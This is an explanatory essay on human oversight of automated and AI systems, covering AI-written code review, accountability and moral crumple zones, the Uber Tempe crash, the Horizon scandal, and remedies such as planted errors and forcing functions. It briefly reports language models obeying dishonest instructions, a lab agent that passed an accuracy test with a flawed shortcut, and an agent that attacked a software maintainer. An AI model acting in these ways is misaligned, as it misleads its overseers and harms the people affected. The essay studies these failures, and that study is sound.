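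The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. If the 89% also held in early 2025, then 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review. The amount of code that entered the product without a colleague's review may therefore have grown about ninefold. On the same assumption, the number of pull requests with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65.

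Automated review could more than make up the difference if it catches faults that people miss. But as with the five checkers, it adds little if the reviewing AI misses the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers.

The evidence that people accept AI-written code with little scrutiny is weak. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that those attributed to AI were no less likely to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those written by people. It found that they were merged faster, perhaps because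 they were smaller and more focused. The extra comments could mean that reviewers were more engaged, as the paper suggests, or that they found more problems.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. This probably underestimates AI use, since people can use AI without leaving traces. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces. The review rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap.

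That result suggests that the review rate depends more on who submits the code than on whether AI wrote it. For the audit's "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the share of pull requests reviewed by humans fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. But colleagues had reviewed only about half of these people's pull requests in early 2024, before the audit could detect any AI agents. Very productive or trusted programmers may always have faced fewer checks, and agents now let them produce far more code under the same light review.

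### What a flat revert rate can show

If thinner review were letting more faults through, we would expect developers to undo more changes afterwards. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo earlier pull requests, fell slightly while output doubled. He and colleagues also describe the *merge rate*, the share of pull requests that the company accepted, as essentially flat. But it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share not accepted rose from 9% to 15%, which is not trivial. Still, the merge rate is weak evidence of quality once reviewers have become more lenient or automated.

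Reverts are better evidence because they happen after review. But the revert rate depends on more than quality. It equals

f × n × u

where f is the share of changes with a serious fault, n is the share of those faults that someone notices, and u is the share of noticed faults that people handle by undoing the change instead of repairing it. Suppose 4% of changes have a serious fault, people notice half of these, and they always undo them. The revert rate is 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% but people notice only a quarter, the rate is still 2%. Faults that nobody has noticed have then gone from 2% of changes to 6%.

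The study doesn't show that this happened. But u may have shifted, since developers with fast AI tools might prefer to repair a fault. The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew to 2.6 times its earlier level, while the number of all pull requests grew to 1.8 times, so the share that fixed bugs became about 44% larger. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones in AI-written code. They found no significant difference between how often developers followed an AI-written change with a bug fix and how often they followed it with a new feature in the next one or two weeks.

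The flat revert rate is therefore decent evidence against a sudden wave of broken code, which is all that He and colleagues claim, but it is poor evidence about a fault like the one with the flatmate. If a change makes the welfare software count flatmates as couples, the program still runs, the tests pass, and the refusals go out on time, so no programmer has a reason to undo the change until enough claimants complain.

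The revert rate also doesn't show whether anyone understands the code, which matters for accountability. A company can have few reverts for years. When a tribunal asks why a rule in the code works as it does, the company can still find that an agent wrote the rule, another AI system reviewed it and an employee approved it without comment.

### Developers who say they are accountable

Developers mostly accept that they remain responsible when they use AI. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) examines the writings of four well-known programmers who adopted coding agents early, in 2025. All four held themselves fully accountable for the results, whoever had written the code. The paper also reports a survey of 242 people, conducted in August and September 2026, of whom 171 used coding agents regularly. Both users and non-users agreed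 almost unanimously that developers should be held accountable for an agent's mistakes.

The researchers recruited respondents through their contacts and LinkedIn groups, and most of those who named a country worked in Germany, so the survey doesn't represent developers in general. It also measured opinions rather than behavior. People can sincerely believe that they should answer for code and still approve it without reading it when they're busy. Of the agent users in the survey, 69% were willing to take some risks to get the most out of their tools.

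These answers don't necessarily conflict with those of the engineers who placed responsibility elsewhere in the supply chain, because Ververs and colleagues asked about mistakes in the code, while Widder and Nafus asked about harms from its use. An integrator at the welfare company could accept blame for a crash and still regard wrongful refusals as the office's responsibility.

One of the four programmers, Peter Steinberger, also created OpenClaw. He described his ownership of AI-written code as looking after the overall design and checking selected parts. OpenClaw's licence, a common one for free software, disclaims all liability. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a programmer can accept responsibility for the code he publishes without accepting it for whatever a stranger's agent does. But the maintainer whom the agent attacked needed somebody to answer for the attack, and a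 programmer's sense of ownership over the code did not make anyone answerable for it.

The survey also suggests that developers have remained accountable while giving up some control. The researchers used the four programmers' writings to predict who would do each of a range of tasks. Most of the predictions they could test still held for agent users in 2026. In two cases, one involving planning, users now preferred to share tasks with the agent that the early adopters had kept for themselves. If this continues, developers could be held responsible for choices they only partly made.

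Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls the result an *unowned judgment*, one that AI has shaped and that nobody is prepared to stand behind. His main example is peer review of scientific papers. A reviewer who uses AI to polish the wording of her own objections can defend them, but one who submits AI-generated objections she can't evaluate is formally responsible for a judgment she doesn't hold. Ye argues that asking whether a reviewer used AI doesn't distinguish these cases, and that it would be better to ask whether she can explain the judgment, respond to a challenge and correct it if it is wrong. This is a position paper with two illustrative cases, so it doesn't show how common such judgments are.

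People may also hide the AI's share of the work. Ye cites interviews by Xiao and colleagues in Chinese newsrooms. Journalists there used AI to draft, summarise and translate, but were reluctant to tell co-workers, who might think them lazy or careless. An editor who doesn't know that AI wrote a summary has no particular reason to check it against the source.

The same question applies to the silent approvals at the company in He and colleagues' study. Each approval has a person's name on it, so in theory the company knows whom to ask. The records don't show how many of those people could have explained the code they approved.

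## Who is held responsible when oversight fails?

If a court finds that the office wrongly refused the flatmate's claim, the easiest person to blame is the caseworker, because her name is on the approval. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that folds up in a crash and protects the people inside. An operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled protects that system and the people who built it. Elish thinks this can happen by accident or on purpose, and that news coverage often contributes to it.

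One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. The managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but kept the reactor running.

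Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects that the public story left out the designers, managers and regulators. Her concept therefore applies only when a person had limited control and received more blame than that control justified.

### A death in Tempe

Elish opens her article with the Uber crash of March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona. The car, with Uber employee Rafaela Vasquez at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in detail.

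The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, although Uber banned phone use at the wheel. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes, she looked there 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she hadn't. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

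The software had also failed. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it labelled Herzberg a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. It did not alert Vasquez during that second. Even after the delay, it did not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only when it could prevent a collision completely.

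Uber had removed other protections. It had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking during self-driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones, and dismissed nine of them. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode and had received a reward for good performance.

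Several people could have prevented the death or made it less likely:

| Change | Who could have made it | Evidence that it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Vasquez | The NTSB judged that she would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force |
| Leaving the Volvo's emergency braking on | Uber, with Volvo's help | Prevented the collision in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the others |
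| Software that allows for people crossing anywhere and remembers their path | Uber | Prevented the crash in Uber's own simulation |
| Keeping a second person in the car | Uber | A second pair of eyes, but no estimate of the effect |
| Checking the camera recordings regularly | Uber | Might have exposed the phone use, but no estimate of the effect |
| Reviewing safety plans before allowing tests | Arizona | No estimate of the effect |

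The simulations came from companies with an interest in the result, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors in its own. An independent test on a closed course gave similar results for the braking system. Any one of the first three changes might have prevented the death, so asking who could have done so does not lead to a single person.

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A year and a half later, prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she accepted three years of supervised probation. According to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, the endangerment offence was a felony that a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

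Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal. Arizona also suspended Uber's tests. Chiodo and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, and that the law did not hold the company accountable in any way. But the settlement avoided a trial, so no court had to decide how much of the fault was Uber's. In 2020, Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

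It is doubtful that Vasquez meets the first condition of Elish's concept, because she had working brakes, training and enough time. She would fit much more clearly if she had been watching the road and had still missed Herzberg in the dark. But the NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop monitoring a system properly because it seldom fails. It calls people "very poor" at watching automation for failures. Uber made its safety depend on that ability, then removed the colleague who might have kept Vasquez attentive.

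The second condition fits better. The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, but only Vasquez was convicted. The NTSB investigates causes and by law does not assign blame, so its list doesn't establish how much blame she deserved. She was responsible for choosing to watch a show while her car drove through a city at night. She was also a crumple zone to the extent that her conviction made people stop asking about the decisions Uber had made months earlier.

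### What observers judge, and what reviewers feel and do

A conviction depends on the law, the evidence and a prosecutor's choices, so it is a poor measure of whom people blame. In 2020, Awad and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for hypothetical accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

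The Tempe crash belongs to the second kind, since the software failed to react and the driver failed to step in. The researchers worried that juries would react too weakly to faults in self-driving cars, and suggested that regulators set safety standards instead of leaving them to the courts. But participants in the experiment made snap judgements about short stories, whereas jurors hear weeks of evidence about what a company knew. The experiment also doesn't show whether people distribute blame fairly. Some participants may have thought that a machine can't deserve blame, which is reasonable if they would have blamed its maker instead.

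The same pattern may not hold in an office. A driver who fails to brake has visibly done nothing, while a caseworker has approved a document. We can't tell from the car experiment whether claimants would blame her more because she took an active step, or less because they see her as following the system.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant available to 159 students in a statistics course. Each week, the tutors read at least five anonymised conversations and gave feedback on the assistant's mistakes. The tutors found the work mostly tolerable and felt free to do it in their own way, but it was repetitive, and they could not see whether their feedback changed anything.

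The researchers then changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations and share interesting ones with each other. The tutors valued both features but remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. They had some reason for doubt, since the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before using it and updated the assistant with it only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for the lack of a reliable way for overseers' feedback to change what the system does.

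This study did not measure whether the tutors felt responsible for the assistant's mistakes, and eight tutors in one course, with little at stake, can't represent caseworkers. But it does show how, if an assistant gives a student bad advice, the university could point to the tutors who reviewed its conversations, while the tutors doubt that their reviews had any effect. The caseworker has more control over a single claim, since she can stop a refusal. But if she has reported the software's mistakes about flatmates ten times and nothing has changed, she may stop reporting them.

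We also can't tell from people's feelings how they will behave. In experiments published in 2025, Köbis and colleagues measured behaviour directly. Participants earned more money for reporting higher die rolls, so they could profit by lying. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others instructed a machine to report for them. When they only had to set the machine's general goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, no more than about one in six chose to be fully honest. Those who had to give the machine explicit rules were more honest than those who set a goal.

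The type of instruction therefore mattered a great deal. To cheat with explicit rules, a person has to write down the lie ("report a six when the die shows a three"). With a goal, she can ask for profit without telling the machine to lie. The researchers think that vague instructions make it easier for people to distance themselves from the wrongdoing, though the figures alone can't prove what people felt. Language models were also much more likely than people to obey fully dishonest instructions.

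These participants gave orders and did not review anything, so the results apply more to the welfare office's manager than to the caseworker. The manager might hesitate to write a rule telling the software to treat all flatmates as couples, because the rule would be illegal and have her name on it. But she may feel comfortable asking for "fewer overpayments", even if the software achieves this the same way. Observers who look only at the approval will blame the caseworker, although the incentive came from the manager.

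### Could it be that nobody is responsible?

A crumple zone puts blame on the wrong person. Some philosophers worry about harms for which there is no right person to blame. In 2004, Andreas Matthias called this the *responsibility gap* and argued for it from machines that keep learning after their makers release them. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
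2. When a machine learns from experience, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control what it will do.
3. The machine can't be responsible, because it isn't a moral agent.
4. So when such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody whom we can justly hold responsible, although we feel that somebody should be.

The argument depends on how precisely someone must be able to predict a machine's behaviour to be responsible for it. If they must predict the exact mistake, the second premise is true, since nobody at Uber could have known that the software would fail to recognise Elaine Herzberg at 9:58 that evening. But the first premise is then too strict, because someone who lets an aggressive dog run loose in a park is responsible for a bite even if they couldn't predict which child it would bite. If people only have to predict the kind of mistake, the first premise is plausible,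 but the second is often false. Uber trained its drivers for people who cross away from crosswalks, so it knew its cars would meet them.

The argument for a responsibility gap is stronger when nobody had reason to expect that kind of mistake. Suppose the welfare software starts refusing claimants whose forms were scanned on a particular machine, because of a faint mark that no tester had noticed. The maker tested carefully, the office monitored results, and the caseworker could not see the pattern. Somebody still decided to use software whose mistakes were hard to predict. Defenders of the gap reply that this decision may have been reasonable, and that nobody is to blame for a reasonable decision that turns out badly. They have a point, but the same is true of a well-tested drug with a rare side effect, so learning machines would not have created an entirely new problem.

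Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no such gap, and that the argument for one relies on too narrow an idea of responsibility. We can hold people responsible by judging that an act reflects their character, asking them to justify it, or imposing a penalty. If one of these doesn't fit, another might. The maker of the welfare software may not deserve punishment for the scanner problem, but claimants can still demand that it explain and repair the fault. This won't satisfy someone who thinks that a serious harm calls for blame, because a duty to explain doesn't mean that anyone did wrong.

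Peter Königs took a different approach in 2022. He allowed that there may be responsibility gaps but asked why they would be so bad, and found the usual reasons weaker than people assume. A country can compensate victims through insurance or a fund without finding anyone at fault, and it can encourage makers to be careful by requiring them to pay for harm even when they were not negligent. Such rules would address the practical worries fairly well if lawmakers introduced them. The argument is less convincing for a claimant who wants somebody to admit that the office wronged her, since a fund could cover her rent without anyone admitting it.

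Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose filling this gap with a duty they call *strict moral answerability*. Under this duty, a person who sets an AI agent to work must answer to the people it affects, even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions beforehand. Their example is a research-group leader whose agent handles her correspondence. If the agent sends unpublished results to a journalist, she may have written sensible instructions and may not deserve blame, but she still owes her colleagues an account of what she told the agent to protect and why that failed.

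This approach can reduce scapegoating if people apply the condition about precautions carefully. In the welfare office, the manager chose the software, the rules and the time per file, so she had many chances to take precautions. The caseworker saw the refusal only when it appeared on her screen. The caseworker owes an explanation for not reading the landlord's letter, but not for the software treating flatmates as couples. If the office holds her answerable for everything she approves, strict answerability will create another crumple zone.

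### Meaningful human control

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to prevent the gap by setting out conditions under which people have *meaningful human control* over an automated system, so that someone can fairly be responsible for what it does. According to Baum and colleagues, the account has two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the system's design or operation to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

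Having someone watch every action is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition. Uber's car had a person at the wheel but failed the tracking condition, at least in the moments before the crash. A person crossing the road is a reason to slow down, and the software did not respond to it until 1.2 seconds before impact. The welfare software fails in the same way if the landlord's letter would not change its recommendation. The office can test this by adding the letter to the file and running the claim again.

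Tracing is harder to test. Vasquez had learned about the software's limits, and Uber's engineers knew how it classified objects, so several people might have formally met the condition. But understanding a system's limits is not much use to a person whose job makes it hard to keep paying attention. The disagreement over whether Vasquez was a scapegoat is about whether she was in a suitable position to take responsibility, and the account doesn't resolve it.

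The account also leaves open whose reasons should count. A self-driving car could respond correctly to vehicles and traffic lights and still drive in a way that doesn't reflect its passenger's preference for arriving safely over arriving quickly. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish immediate reasons, such as the need to brake now, from more distant ones, such as a person's plans and values. In the welfare office, the manager may want to spend less while the law requires the office to pay everyone who qualifies. Software that followed the manager's wishes would meet the tracking condition for her and fail it for the claimants. The account is therefore most useful for ruling out cases where the human is present only for show, and it needs a further argument about whose wishes the system should follow.

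### Do more explanations make it harder to assign responsibility?

Involved interaction, in which the program consults a person several times, reveals more about how the program works but makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it "unavoidable".

The trade-off certainly exists in some cases. Suppose the caseworker must tell the welfare software whether a gift counts as income and whether the flatmate is a partner. She wrongly answers yes to both, and either answer alone puts the claimant over the limit. If an investigator changes one answer and reruns the claim, the software still refuses it, so neither answer appears to matter, although together they caused the refusal.

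With two yes-or-no questions, the investigator can solve the problem by testing all four combinations of answers. With 20, there are about a million combinations. Questions can also depend on earlier answers. If the caseworker had said that the flatmate was not a partner, the software might have asked next who pays the electricity bill, and nobody knows what she would have answered. So, as Chiodo and colleagues say, even a complete record can leave some causes unclear.

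But the trade-off can sometimes be avoided. In many claims, a single answer decides the outcome, and one rerun will show which answer it was. The investigator may also not need to separate the causes if the same person gave all the wrong answers, or if the question itself was misleading. A recorded question such as "Do they live together as a couple (yes/no)?", with no link to the letter, is evidence against whoever designed it. Without the record, the investigator would have only an approval with the caseworker's name on it.

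Responsibility that is easy to assign can still be assigned incorrectly. The simplest arrangements create crumple zones because they let us identify the human contribution at once. Chiodo and colleagues class Uber's test car as the simplest type of all and regard the outcome as scapegoating, which suggests that clear attribution can be a defect. A designer who had to choose between easy attribution and a detailed record would usually do better to keep the record, even if it leads to a longer argument about who was responsible.

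Courts can still order compensation when the cause of a harm is unclear. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some victims had been exposed to asbestos by several employers, and nobody could prove which exposure caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords held each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure.

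Suppose a victim is owed £200,000 and worked ten years for one employer and five years for each of two others, with similar exposure throughout. The first employer owes £100,000 and the others £50,000 each. If one of those two has gone bankrupt, the victim receives only £150,000. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma later that year, so that a victim can claim the full amount from any responsible employer, who can then seek contributions from the rest. This rule would suit the welfare claimant better, because she could claim from the office, which could then seek money from its suppliers. Proportional shares would also be hard to calculate for software, because a bad label or a missing document has no equivalent of years of exposure.

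### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office scandal in Britain involved all three failures of oversight, though it did not involve artificial intelligence. The Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by a company that became part of Fujitsu, in 1999. Subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran local branches, had to use it. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference. It also had a long history of bringing its own prosecutions. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, many of them for theft or false accounting.

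The first failure was that Horizon's faults were hidden. Its errors could create shortfalls where no money was missing. A subpostmaster could see that the total was wrong but often couldn't investigate the transactions behind it. Fujitsu's engineers could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Many subpostmasters later recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else had such problems, which kept them from learning that the system might be at fault.

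The second was trust in the computer's record. The total looked authoritative enough to be accepted without a persuasive explanation. Post Office investigators often treated a shortfall as evidence of dishonesty or carelessness, not as something to explain. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, which defendants could rarely get. Some pleaded guilty to false accounting because they feared prison for theft.

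Even a system that is almost always right can lead investigators to suspect many innocent people. In a hypothetical example, 12,000 branches submit accounts every month, and a fault creates a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000. The system is right 99.99% of the time but produces about 14 false shortfalls a year, or more than 200 in 15 years. Investigators look mainly at accounts with shortfalls. If theft causes unexplained shortfalls as often as the fault does, half of the people they investigate are innocent. The same reasoning applies to any rare error that triggers an accusation.

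The third failure was divided accountability. Fujitsu ran the system and kept records of known errors, while the Post Office dealt with the subpostmasters and took them to court. Prosecutors relied on Fujitsu for technical evidence, and courts relied on both organisations to disclose the faults. People who knew less about the errors decided whom to prosecute, and many of them did not look hard for any.

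This arrangement spread accountability thinly between the two organisations and concentrated it on the subpostmasters, whom the Post Office's contracts made liable for losses. The subpostmasters resemble Elish's operators, except that they used Horizon without being responsible for overseeing it. That was the Post Office's job, and its investigators and lawyers should have questioned the record before they accused anyone.

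More than 500 claimants took the Post Office to court, and in 2019 a High Court judge ruled that Horizon's errors could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts. In 2021, the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions and strongly criticised the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose problems. In 2024, Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more convictions.

The public inquiry led by Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, and that the organisation still maintained that the system's data were always accurate. Responsibility had become hard to locate, but some people also had information that should have stopped the prosecutions and either did not pass it on or did not act on it. At least 13 people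 may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal.

Horizon was ordinary software, with rules written by programmers and errors that engineers could find, describe and repair. In Burrell's terms, the obstacles to understanding it were secrecy and lack of technical knowledge, so disclosure could help a great deal. Fujitsu's error records gave the claimants' lawyers evidence that juries in the criminal trials had mostly never seen. Disclosing a language model's internal numbers would help a welfare claimant much less.

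The organisations' behaviour in the Horizon case could be repeated with AI. A welfare office can presume that its software is right, ask the claimant to prove otherwise and keep the relevant records with a supplier, whatever kind of software it uses. A language model would also write a justification for each refusal, which Horizon never did. The claimant would then have to dispute both a figure and a fluent explanation of it, and an official who had approved the refusal could cite that explanation in her own defence.

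## What makes human oversight work better?

The welfare office could have prevented the wrongful refusal in several ways. The caseworker could have judged the claim before seeing the software's answer, or the software could have shown her which documents to check. A manager could have suspended all refusals based on a couple's joint income until someone had tested them. These changes address different failures, and some have much better evidence than others.

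| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Accepting wrong answers | Mixed results from experiments |
| Explanations built to be checked | Misreading and accepting wrong answers | Fairly good where answers can be proved, weak for matters of judgement |
| Planted errors | Accepting wrong answers | Good for measuring misses, weaker for keeping reviewers alert |
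| A named person who can stop the system | Diluted responsibility | Mostly argument and case studies |
| Records of who decided what | Diluted responsibility | Mostly argument and past investigations |
| Audits of override patterns | Accepting wrong answers and diluted responsibility | Sound statistics, but little evidence on whether decisions improve |

### Judging before seeing the answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

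Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps on 199 people from an online work platform. Participants saw a photo of a meal and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI system suggested swaps and explained them, but overlooked the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestions at once. Depending on the forcing step, participants had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestions and could then revise it, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestions, or had to click a button to see them.

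| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestions shown at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. But people still did much better on those meals without AI.

The forcing steps also had a drawback that the averages don't show. The gain of 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have raised the overall score by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. So people must have done about 5 points worse on the meals where the AI was right, presumably because they rejected some good suggestions. An office might accept that if following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

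Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences may be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. An office that lets caseworkers choose their favourite interface may therefore end up with the one that leads them to miss the most errors.

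Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three steps, so their experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait. Other studies are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Judging first didn't help in the heart-sound trial either.

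One possible reason is that anyone who looked carefully at the meal could see the ingredient the AI had missed, but nobody can see future violence in a patient's file. If so, judging first would help the caseworker most when the file contains something like the landlord's letter and she has time to find it.

### Explanations built to be checked

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation did this. In all five results where it did, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence score had the same effect without an explanation.

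Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable, presumably knowing the results, which makes the match less impressive. The five successes also came from tasks such as mazes and factual questions, where somebody can prove an answer right. Fok and Weld acknowledge that most decisions don't allow such proof.

Their theory does explain why checking can be so valuable. Suppose a person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right and solves the problem herself when it is wrong. Her final accuracy is

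a + (1 − a) × h

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is her own accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right only 10% of the time and the person 80%. Together they reach 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, so even a very poor adviser helps a little. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would reach 99%. In practice, checks sometimes fail, and people may do worse on the cases that the AI finds hard.

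What an explanation needs to contain depends on the question. One marked path can show that a maze has a way out. It doesn't help much in working out which of three exits is nearest, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need the shortest path to each. A refusal that cites only the evidence in its favour has the same weakness. The caseworker can confirm that the claimant and her flatmate share an address, but she also needs to know whether anything in the file suggests they aren't a couple.

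The software should therefore list evidence on both sides and name the document each item comes from. This would not help with letters that the software never receives, so the screen should also show which documents the software did not read.

Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness less important than its verifiability for a single decision, though faithfulness still matters to someone who has to fix the software.

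Making an explanation easier to inspect doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. In their final study, people using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, which an evaluation of only speed and satisfaction would have missed.

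### Planting errors

A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether she has missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without causing an obvious failure. Participants often missed these silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't expose the defect, and others misinterpreted evidence of it.

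An office can plant silent errors to estimate how many of the software's errors its caseworkers miss. Suppose it plants 400 faulty files over a year and the caseworkers catch 280, or 70%. If they also catch 700 of the software's own errors, the software probably made about 1,000, and the caseworkers missed about 300.

This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the office plants obvious typing mistakes, caseworkers might catch 90% of them but only half of the software's real errors. If they catch 700 real errors, the office will then estimate that about 78 slipped through, when 700 did. The planted errors should therefore resemble real ones that the office has found through appeals or by deciding old claims again from scratch.

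Results for individuals are also imprecise. A caseworker who catches 28 of 40 planted errors scores 70%, but her true rate could easily be between 56% and 84%. That range is too wide to rank her against a colleague, though her score could show that she needs help.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans. Reading a benefit file is a different task, so an office would have to test whether planted errors work there.

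The office can use the checking rule to estimate how many faulty files to plant. If the software gets only 1% of claims wrong, a check takes 10 euros' worth of the caseworker's time but is worth just 2 euros to her. Planting 43 faulty files among 1,000 real ones would raise the error rate to just over 5%, enough to make checking worthwhile. This works only if missing a planted error costs her as much as missing a real one.

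Checking all 1,043 files would cost 10,430 euros. If she catches all ten real errors and each would have cost a family 2,000 euros, the checks prevent 20,000 euros of harm. The office must also make sure no planted refusal reaches a claimant.

### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

An AI agent can reach a correct result by a wrong method, and reviewers who check only the result may miss this. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, examines a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. It distinguishes between steering an agent before it works, monitoring it while it works, and auditing its work afterwards.

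In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's accuracy test. The researchers found the mistake only when they audited the agent's steps.

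Such audits can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents' log for this one trivia question contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. An audit also comes too late if the agent has already deleted a file or sent a letter.

Passi and Singh describe a graph for monitoring whether an agent's analysis still makes sense. A walking fly's left and right front legs alternate, so the lines for the two legs should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, the researcher can see immediately that something is wrong. But the graph may not reveal a shift of one video frame, which can happen because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. The lines still look plausible even though every label is attached to the wrong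 frame.

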